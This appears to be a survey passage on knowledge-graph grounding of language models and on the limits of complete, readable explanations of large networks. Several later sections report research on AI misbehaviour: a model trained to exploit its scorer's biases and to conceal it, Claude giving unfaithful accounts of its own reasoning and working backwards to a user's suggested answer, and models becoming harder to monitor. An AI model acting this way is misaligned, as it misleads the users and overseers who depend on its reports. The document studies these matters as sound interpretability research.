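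The CCoR method has the language model choose relations, while a database finds the entities. A query follows "winner → worked with" for all 97 actors at once. CCoR then turns the condition "American" into a second chain of relations and adds it to the query. Earlier search methods often relied on the model's memory to check such conditions, and the model might wrongly recall that the British director Tom Hooper is American.

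*Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by looking ahead. The program explores up to three steps from the start, then passes information from distant entities back towards nearer ones before choosing which triples to show the model. For example, if the question is which of a singer's songs won a certain award, all the songs look equally promising until the search reaches the award.

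### Writing only paths that exist

Graph-constrained reasoning, another method from 2024, prevents the model from inventing links. Before the model writes anything, a program collects the short paths that start at Paris and stores them in a prefix tree, which merges paths for as long as they are the same. A small tree might hold three:

- Paris → capital of → France → currency → euro
- Paris → capital of → France → official language → French
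- Paris → twinned with → Rome → country → Italy

The first two paths share a branch up to France. While the model writes a path, the program looks up which tokens can come next in the tree and gives all others a probability of zero. Suppose each relation is one token, and after "France" the model gives "currency" a probability of 0.5, "official language" 0.1 and "president" 0.4. This tree has no path through "president", so the program removes that token and rescales the other two to 0.83 and 0.17.

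This hard constraint guarantees only that the path exists, and the path to French is in the tree too. Because the program corrects one token at a time, an early choice can leave no good way to continue, as in CASPER. If the model begins with "twinned with", it can only go on to Rome and Italy. A second language model, which the tree does not constrain, reads several of these paths and writes the final answer.

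### Graphs built from text

Many organisations have documents but no knowledge graph. GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation) builds one by using a language model to list the entities and relations in each passage, then joining the results. The original version also groups closely linked entities and has the model summarise each group, which helps with broad questions about a whole collection. Many researchers now use the name for any system that puts part of a graph into a prompt.

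*Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that check extracted triples against a list of permitted relations and remove duplicates. These checks can't catch every misreading. If a document says that France used the franc until 2002, a model might extract (France, currency, franc), which has the right form. A reader can find the mistake only if the triple is linked to its source passage.

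Turning text into a graph can reduce calls to a language model without making answers more accurate. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) asked 80 questions about 40 new facts from documents. A language model with the passage in its prompt answered all of them correctly, and so did a system that first moved the facts into a graph. The graph system made half as many calls to the language model because it extracted each fact once and looked it up afterwards.

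### Paths as a training reward

A graph can also help to train a model that will later answer without it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If only the final answer counts, "euro" gets full marks even if the reasoning before it is wrong. A reward based on paths also gives points for the right steps. It might give one point for "euro" and half a point for each of the two triples that appears in the written reasoning. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, which uses graphs as a source of training problems for small specialised models.

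A path reward encourages the model to write the path, but not to depend on it. A model that already knows the answer can earn the extra points by adding the two triples. *LIFT* (2025) instead trains for dependence. It replaces one reasoning step with a false statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score of step i = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning with step i replaced)

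Suppose replacing the step "France uses the euro" with a false statement lowers the probability of the answer "euro" from 0.9 to 0.3. The step's score is then ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, which means the answer hardly depended on the step. Training aims to raise these scores.

### Results on WebQSP and CWQ

WebQSP contains 1,639 test questions from people's web searches, most of which take one or two steps through Freebase. CWQ has about 3,500 harder ones, made by adding steps, conditions and comparisons to questions from WebQSP. The usual score is the share of questions for which the output includes a correct answer, although researchers differ in the details and in what they call it. RoG scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. These are results published in 2026, except for the last row:

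| Method | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no graph | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.5% | 38.6% |
| CCoR | GPT-3.5-turbo | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no graph | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 47.0% |
| Foresight-over-Graph | GPT-4o | 91.6% | 87.0% |
| ToG | GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.8% | 54.7% |
| Search-on-Graph | GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| Search with a decision model | GLM-5.3-Flash | 89.7% | 81.6% |
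| SoG-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 88.7% |

The rows for GLM-5.3-Flash come from *Delegate or Pay* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026), which tests all three methods on the same questions and graph. Search-on-Graph gives the language model nearly everything it finds. Terrenzi and Ayvaz instead have a smaller "decision model" read most of that material. For a question about Inter Milan's head coach, the decision model picks one of the club's 199 relations and sifts through 73 records of managers, while the main model receives only short summaries. SoG-R1, which Terrenzi and Ayvaz cite for comparison, trains a small model separately for each set of questions, partly by reinforcement learning.

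The graph added about 25 points on WebQSP and 40 on CWQ for GPT-4o, now an old model. These benchmarks are less informative for newer models. When Terrenzi and Ayvaz replaced GLM-5.3-Flash with the much larger GLM-5.3, WebQSP accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.6%. On CWQ questions with explicit conditions, CCoR scored 68.4% with GPT-4.1-mini and 70.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. Neither comparison includes the newer models without a graph, so how much the graph helps them is unknown.

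*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) does include that baseline. It tests six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 other questions. Their average F1 was 0.30 from memory and 0.63 when given the right part of the graph, though the two prompts also differed in wording. On the 12 questions that needed four steps, the models did better from memory (0.55 against 0.43), but the supplied facts contained the full answer to only four of those questions.

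Whether a knowledge graph helps a language model seems to depend more on which facts the model has already learned than on how strong it is. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who work for the company that makes the graph database they used, tested GPT-5.2 on medical exam questions. It scored 92.7% alone and 92.0% with a public medical graph. On four-option questions about invented drugs and diseases, it scored 21.3% alone and 100% with a graph. Weaker models showed the same pattern.

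However, models can sometimes answer questions about new facts without a graph. On questions about 13 drugs approved in 2026, models without the graph were right about 84% of the time, partly because drug names contain clues to their use. Freebase, the graph behind WebQSP, consists of public facts, so a stronger model may gain little from it but still need a graph for a hospital's private records.

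### Four claims about a path

When a system answers "euro" and displays Paris → France → euro, a reader could take this to mean four things:

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The path exists in the graph | The model invented a triple |
| The path supports the answer | The path answers a different question |
| The model used the path | The model wrote "euro" from memory |
| Without the path, the model would have answered otherwise | The model still answers "euro" when the path is missing |

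A program can check the first claim by looking up each triple. Terrenzi and Ayvaz's system also rejects an answer that doesn't occur in the facts it cites. But the path Paris → France → former currency → French franc would pass this check with "franc" as the answer. The model also writes its answer a second time as ordinary text. The accuracy scores depend on this text, but the program doesn't check it.

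The second claim depends on what the question means. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) use similar training questions to predict the chain of relations that a question asks for, then test whether a set of facts contains that chain. Among the WebQSP questions that passed this test, the predicted chain matched the human-assigned one in only 79.3%. For the rest, the program had usually found a real path for a different reading of the question.

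Even a path that fits the question can contain a false triple. Jwa and colleagues tried to detect false triples by looking for a second path that contradicts the first, but only 2.5% of the facts they checked had a second path between the same two entities. When they planted a wrong fact in the graph, 43.1% of the affected WebQSP questions got a wrong answer that the checks missed.

The third and fourth claims are about the model, so checking the graph cannot settle them. One can also be true without the other. For example, a model might use the path without needing it, taking "euro" from the path when it would have given the same answer from memory if the path were missing.

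Removing the path can also change the answer without showing that the model relied on the path to find it. In Canedo's experiments, models with no facts in the prompt scored 0.30 when told to answer from their own knowledge, but 0.035 when told to use only the facts provided. The second instruction stopped them from giving answers they could otherwise produce. Under such an instruction, the path may only allow the model to give an answer it had already learned in training.

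Replacing the facts while letting the model use its memory is a better test of the fourth claim. Canedo gave each question the facts for a different question, and the average F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.23. It was 0.55 on questions that a model could answer from memory and 0.006 on the others. The models therefore needed the path for questions they couldn't answer from memory, but could often do without it for the rest.

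### GRACE: one question, five graphs

Pham and colleagues test the third claim more directly by changing what the graph says. They took 4,028 questions with known paths in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and made five versions of the graph for each. The model always chooses from the same four options: the real answer, a substitute, another wrong answer and "insufficient information". These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, when it always received the graph:

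| Version | Change to the graph | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Euro | 60.9% |
| Broken | Removes a triple from the path | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Type matching | Adds similar entities, such as the franc as a former currency | Euro | 59.3% |
| Topological | Adds entities with many links, such as the EU | Euro | 59.9% |
| Swapping | Puts the franc in place of the euro | French franc | 42.4% |

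The extra entities lowered accuracy only a little. Swapping lowered it the most, as it would if the model often relied on its memory instead of the graph. If the model answers "euro" with the clean graph and "franc" with the swapped one, its answer has followed the path. Accuracy was 60.9% with the clean graphs and 42.4% with the swapped ones, so the model got both answers right on between 3.3% (60.9 + 42.4 − 100) and 42.4% of questions, and failed this test on most of them. Memory isn't the only possible cause, because the model was also wrong on 39% of the clean graphs, where the path was complete and true.

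Swapped facts resemble real changes in the world. Bulgaria, for example, adopted the euro in January 2026, and a model trained on older text may still give its currency as the lev. Some systems save money by deciding from the question alone whether to consult the graph, but the question doesn't show whether the graph contradicts what the model learned in training. When Pham and colleagues tried this approach, one version skipped 68% of the lookups, and accuracy on swapped graphs fell from 42.4% to 32.7%.

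Their remedy leaves the language model and its facts unchanged and adds a small network that reads the question and the whole graph. This network passes information between triples that share an entity, scores each triple's relevance to the question, and adds the scores to the prompt. It also estimates whether the graph as a whole is sufficient. If that estimate is below a threshold, the system answers "insufficient information" without calling the language model.

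The network learns sufficiency from pairs of clean and broken graphs. If γ is its score for a graph and m is a chosen margin, training reduces

log(1 + e^(m − γ(clean) + γ(broken)))

which is small when the clean graph scores well above the broken one. A similar term makes a graph score higher with its own question than with someone else's. The two parts of the remedy had different effects:

| System | Clean | Broken | Type matching |
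|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 62.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| With relevance scores | 69.0% | 47.4% | 66.6% |
| With relevance scores and the sufficiency check | 69.0% | 67.9% | 60.1% |

Relevance scores alone made the model worse at detecting a broken path. If the triple about France's currency is missing, the triple about Paris is still relevant, and highlighting it makes the model more likely to answer. Adding the sufficiency check fixed this and raised average accuracy over all five versions to 62.8%, from 57.2% with the graph alone. However, the check also rejected some complete graphs that contained similar entities.

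The improvement on broken graphs may be misleading. About 99% of them contain an entity labelled "Unknown", and the network could have learned to spot this label instead of judging whether the path was complete. The experiment used only one language model, so it doesn't show whether stronger models follow the graph more closely.

A perfect sufficiency check would stop the system from answering "euro" when the path is missing, so the fourth claim would become true of the system. But when the path is complete, the check lets the question through, and the model can still answer from memory instead of using the path.

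### Scoring the steps apart from the answer

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a remembered answer from one taken from the graph, so some researchers grade the evidence separately. Canedo had models cite the triples they used and measured the share of citations that matched a triple in the prompt. Replacing everything except the path with unrelated facts left answer accuracy unchanged but lowered the citation score from 0.914 to 0.888. Asking for the evidence before the answer raised the citation score by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021. Canedo calls the citation score faithfulness, but it tests only the first of the four claims, since a model can copy a real triple that had no influence on its answer.

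Liu and colleagues score each answer by its source. An answer gets 1 if a database query produced it, 0.5 if a query produced candidates and the model chose among them, and 0 if the model answered from memory. The average score is the knowledge-grounded rate. On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 69.1% for CCoR and 30.3% for ToG. With step-by-step prompting and no graph, it was 0%, although the F1 of those answers was 35.2%.

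They then multiply this rate by F1 to get a combined score, which can hide whether the queries produced the right answers or the wrong ones. Suppose half of a system's answers are completely right, the other half are completely wrong, and queries produced half of all its answers. The combined score is 0.25 whether the queries produced all the right answers or all the wrong ones.

If a query produces the answer, the path is the last part of the computation, as is the path through an extracted tree when a hospital uses the tree to make diagnoses. But a language model chose the relations in the query. It may have chosen "currency" because the question asks for a currency, or because it had already recalled the euro and picked a relation that leads to it. *LIFT* replaces a written step and measures the effect on the answer, which comes closer to testing whether the model uses the step but doesn't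 show how the model chose it.

### When a checkable path is enough

A path in the graph can justify an answer even if the model never depended on it. For example, two true triples can establish that France uses the euro, however the model reached that answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph left the wording of answers as accurate as before but eliminated all the traceable evidence that a reader could use to verify them.

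This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is true, such as a journalist checking a claim or a pharmacist looking up a drug interaction. They need the first two claims to hold and the triples to be correct, and they may have to check the triples against a source outside the graph.

For some of these uses, a system can avoid the problem by returning the result of the graph query and leaving the language model out. Jwa and colleagues did this whenever their predicted chain led to exactly one answer. On held-out questions, these answers were right 89.8% of the time for WebQSP and 95.9% for CWQ, but the method answered only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions, respectively.

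Someone who needs to predict what the model will do needs more than a true path. An editor who changes Bulgaria's currency in the graph needs to know whether the fourth claim holds, because if it doesn't, the model may keep answering "lev". So does a loan applicant whose bank cites an employer's insolvency as the reason for a refusal. Correcting a mistaken insolvency record may not reverse the refusal, because the model may not have needed that fact. An auditor who suspects that the model refused the loan because of the applicant's nationality needs to know whether the third claim holds.

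## Why no complete and readable account of a large network exists

An auditor who wants to establish that a bank's model never refuses a loan because of nationality can't do so by studying one refusal. The auditor needs an account of everything the model does. Small networks can have one. Leandro's formula for a MONK-3 network, for example, names only two features and describes the network perfectly. Nobody has such an account of a large network, and a short argument suggests that nobody will get one:

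1. A complete account must cover everything the network does.
2. For a large network, this takes a very large number of statements.
3. A person can follow only a small number of statements.
4. So no account of a large network is both complete and readable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. The premises rest on evidence of uneven quality.

### How long the account has to be

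A large network's list of weights is already a complete account of it. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each take up 20 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 20,000 long novels. A complete account never needs to be longer than that, but nobody knows how much shorter it could be.

The number of unrelated facts a network stores limits how short a complete account of it can be. Knowing that France uses the euro doesn't reveal which currency Japan uses, so an account of a model that can answer a million unrelated questions needs roughly a million statements, however tidy the model's internal structure. Each of the 300 million triples in Freebase is easy to understand, but reading them all at one per second without a break would take nine and a half years.

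Skills such as grammar and addition may have much shorter descriptions. Huang and colleagues translated transformers exactly into programs whose length grew exponentially with the transformers' depth, but in the models they could decompile, most of the lines were unnecessary. The length of a first description is therefore poor evidence of how short a description can be.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a language model's computation matters for a single prediction. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and whose edges are the operations that add something to those vectors. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 5,022,103 edges for an input of 100 tokens. Nearly all are attention edges, because each head can carry information to each position from that position and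 every earlier one. That makes 5,050 pairs of positions per head, or about 160,000 edges per layer.

Their method starts at the vector that produces the prediction and works backwards. At each step it adds the available edge that contributes most to its node, relative to the node's other incoming edges, until it reaches a chosen number of edges. The researchers then run the model with only those edges and compare its predictions with the full model's. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on passages averaging 40 words.

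About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced model recovered 40% to 60% of the probability that the full model spreads over possible tokens. Recovering more required about ten times as many edges.

If only the most likely token matters, 99.9% of the graph's edges can be removed. But in the 100-token example, the remaining 0.1% is still about 5,000 edges for one token of one text, and each edge carries a vector instead of a readable statement. The smallest graphs also captured shallow statistics, such as how common a word is, and predictions tended to need larger graphs when the model was uncertain. A short account is therefore likely to work best when a prediction is confident or rests on simple statistics, and these predictions least need explaining.

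### More features than units

A long account would be easier to use if each unit in the network stood for one thing. Units usually don't, because the network represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features of a text. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

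| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dated | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by that feature's row and adds the products. For a text that is French but neither legal nor dated, the test for "French" gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The tests for "legal" and "dated" both give −0.5, which a ReLU unit turns into 0. The two units therefore represent all three features without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

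If a text is both French and legal, the units' values add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The tests for "French" and "legal" then each give 0.5, so both features appear at half strength. A network can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most texts.

Neither unit can be interpreted by itself. For example, if unit 1 is at −0.5, the text could be legal or dated. Sawant and Krejčí call such units polysemantic. So an extracted rule with the condition "unit 1 below 0" would have no accurate name.

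Researchers try to undo superposition by training a second network with many more units than the original layer, only a few of which may be active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the small networks that process each position of a transformer after attention. Each of its units, called a feature, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector at one layer, and is 0 unless the sum passes a threshold. The features then combine to predict the output y of the original network at that layer and at later ones. If ŷ is the prediction, training minimises

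sum over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × w × a)

where a is a feature's activity, w is the overall size of its outgoing weights, and λ and c are numbers that the researchers choose. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.

With this method, about a hundred out of up to 30 million features are active at each position. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a sentiment.

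### What circuit tracing recovers

Circuit tracing uses these features to follow a computation from the input to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the features for the networks they imitate. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't measure fidelity on ordinary text.

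To study one prompt, the researchers add back the features' reconstruction errors and fix each head's attention weights at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly. These steps guarantee the match for that prompt, so it isn't evidence that the features describe the real computation. The added errors have no interpretation, and fixing the attention weights leaves out why each head attended where it did.

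The next step is to draw a graph of how the active features affect each other. A link's strength is the activity of its source feature multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of all the links into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so a person sorts the features into groups and labels each group by hand.

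*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

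This intervention is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas. But the graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is therefore faithful but incomplete, even for a one-word answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and write that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A gap in a graph can be hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems Claude wrote, features for the planned rhyme appeared before the line began. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the rhyming word.

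They conclude that a faithful description of the model apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Their result is evidence about one method and one model, and a better method might find a smaller graph. With this method, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph. At two hours per prompt, a thousand people would need a year to get through a million prompts.

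No single percentage describes how much of a large model this work has recovered. The one-quarter figure is a judgement about prompts, the 50% figure measures agreement on selected tokens, and Kervadec and colleagues' 40% to 60% is the share of probability recovered by a graph that nobody has interpreted.

### How much a person can follow

Stan and colleagues connect the limits on what readers can understand to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 finding that people can hold seven items in working memory, give or take two. A decision tree ten tests deep can have 1,023 tests, although any one case passes through only ten of them. A person could therefore check one decision step by step and still have little idea what the tree does overall.

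Miller's limit applies to chunks, units that a person already treats as one thing. A cardiologist may remember "signs of heart failure" as a single item where a student has to remember five. Grouping a rule's conditions under familiar names can therefore make the rule easier to follow without removing any of them. This also means no fixed number of statements separates readable accounts from unreadable ones.

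People can see how a model works and still use it badly. Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others with 3,800 participants. People who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. If the same holds for extracted rules, a bank employee with the full rule list could miss an error that would have been obvious from the decision alone.

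A short rule can be easy to read and still give people the wrong idea, because its content also affects how they understand it. A review by Kliegr and others lists twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people interpret rules. For example, readers may give too much weight to a particular number in a condition, or prefer rules that confirm what they already believe.

These findings support the claim that there is a limit to how much people can follow, but they don't settle whether people understand a tree better than a list, or how quickly understanding falls as rules multiply. More experiments could answer these questions, but tests with people were scarce in the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed. The studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, used rules, logic, knowledge graphs or similar structures to explain or constrain deep networks, and their methods of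 evaluation varied widely.

The same review found that short rule lists and small trees often had high fidelity for tabular data, but that surrogates for images either became too large to read or explained only a narrow set of cases. The conflict between completeness and readability therefore appears well before networks reach the size of a language model.

### Steps that never appear in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is readable but incomplete, because the model runs through all its layers to produce each token and doesn't write down what happens inside them. In the example about Dallas, the model went through Texas as an intermediate step before it wrote any of its answer.

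A rough calculation shows how much the text can leave out. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most 17 bits. At every layer, the model computes a vector, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Most of those bits may be unimportant, but a single token can convey only a tiny part of them.

A model's written account of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum and another determined that it ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a harder problem, and the model worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to that answer.

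The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that some models can now solve harder mathematics problems without writing out their working.

A complete account must therefore describe internal steps as well as written ones, and some of those steps may not correspond to any word people have. Forcing the model to output named concepts doesn't solve this, because a model that relies on reasoning shortcuts can use a familiar name for something other than what people mean by it.

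### Shorter, layered and partial accounts

Structure can make a long account short, but not for every possible function. Ten true-or-false inputs give 1,024 cases, so listing a function's yes-or-no answers takes 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so at most one function in eight million can have a description that short.

Trained networks are not typical functions, however. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularity, and a regularity can have a short description, like the two-state automaton that replaces millions of rules about even numbers of 1s. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude reuses features. Some features involved in addition also appear in other contexts that require adding, and some represent the same idea in several languages. Such shared features were more common in Claude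 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so increasing a network's size may also simplify it in some ways.

Reuse shortens the description of skills but not of unrelated facts, and it can be hard to take advantage of. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe many prompts at once by reading the weights between features directly. The result was often harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt, because superposition creates weights between unrelated features.

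A layered account wouldn't need to be short, because a reader could start with a summary and look up details as needed. If each heading covers ten items in the level below, 30 million features fit into eight levels, with three headings at the top. A reader who follows one route to the bottom sees only 73 items but relies on seven headings. If each heading has a 95% chance of being accurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all seven are accurate is only about 70%.

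Accurate headings may be hard to write, because the same feature can matter for different reasons in different prompts. One of the Texas features responds to texts about law and government in Texas. Only its connection to Texas helped produce "Austin". A heading that mentioned only geography would be misleading for a question about a Texan court.

Many people don't need an account of the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. One of its habits was to end a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing features related to the biases cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. An account of this one habit exposed a cause that the model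 had learned to conceal, although the remaining 12% suggests it wasn't the only cause.

A partial account is less useful to the auditor who wants to prove that nationality never affects a decision. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence of its safety. The auditor could instead change the nationality on thousands of applications and compare the decisions. This requires no account of the model's internals, but it covers only the applications tested.

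A program could also read the account for the auditor, searching millions of links for every chain that leads from nationality to a refusal and showing only what it found. If it found an application on which nationality changed the decision, the auditor could confirm this by running the model twice. If it found none, the auditor would have to trust the program or a proof checked by another program, and Wurm's results show that such proofs can be very hard to obtain. The search would also miss any influence that passed through the unexplained errors or through attention. A language model could summarise the graph in plain English, but the summary's faithfulness would also need testing.

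### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models, which avoid the problem. A bank that decides by a short list of rules, for example, needs no separate explanation.

Rudin considers the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for many problems, particularly those with well-organised data and meaningful features. When many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but little evidence that readable models can match deep networks, because COMPAS isn't known to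 use one.

C4.5's trees were about as accurate as the networks on splice junctions but much less accurate on heart disease, even though the heart disease data came in a table of meaningful features. TREPAN's tree nearly matched the network on heart disease, so a readable model of similar accuracy did exist, as expected from Rudin's argument, but C4.5 had failed to find it.

Images and language are harder because individual raw inputs, such as pixels, mean little. Stan and colleagues found that models with built-in reasoning often match ordinary networks on artificial tests of visual reasoning, but some lose a few points of accuracy on real-world data. These models usually still rely on a network to recognise objects, so only the later steps are readable. Even so, the number of reviewed studies on models with built-in reasoning rose from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 in 2023–mid-2025, while the number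 on extraction fell slightly, from 37 to 35.

No model built to be readable can yet converse or translate like a large language model. A readable model that could do so would still have to contain the facts and rules of usage that those tasks require, and the millions of rules that rule learners produce for knowledge graphs suggest how long it could be. In Rudin's approach, the model is its own explanation, but that explanation still can't be shorter than the task allows. A bank's staff may be able to read all of a model that decides loans from twenty entries on a form, but a company's staff probably couldn't read all of one that answers questions on any subject.
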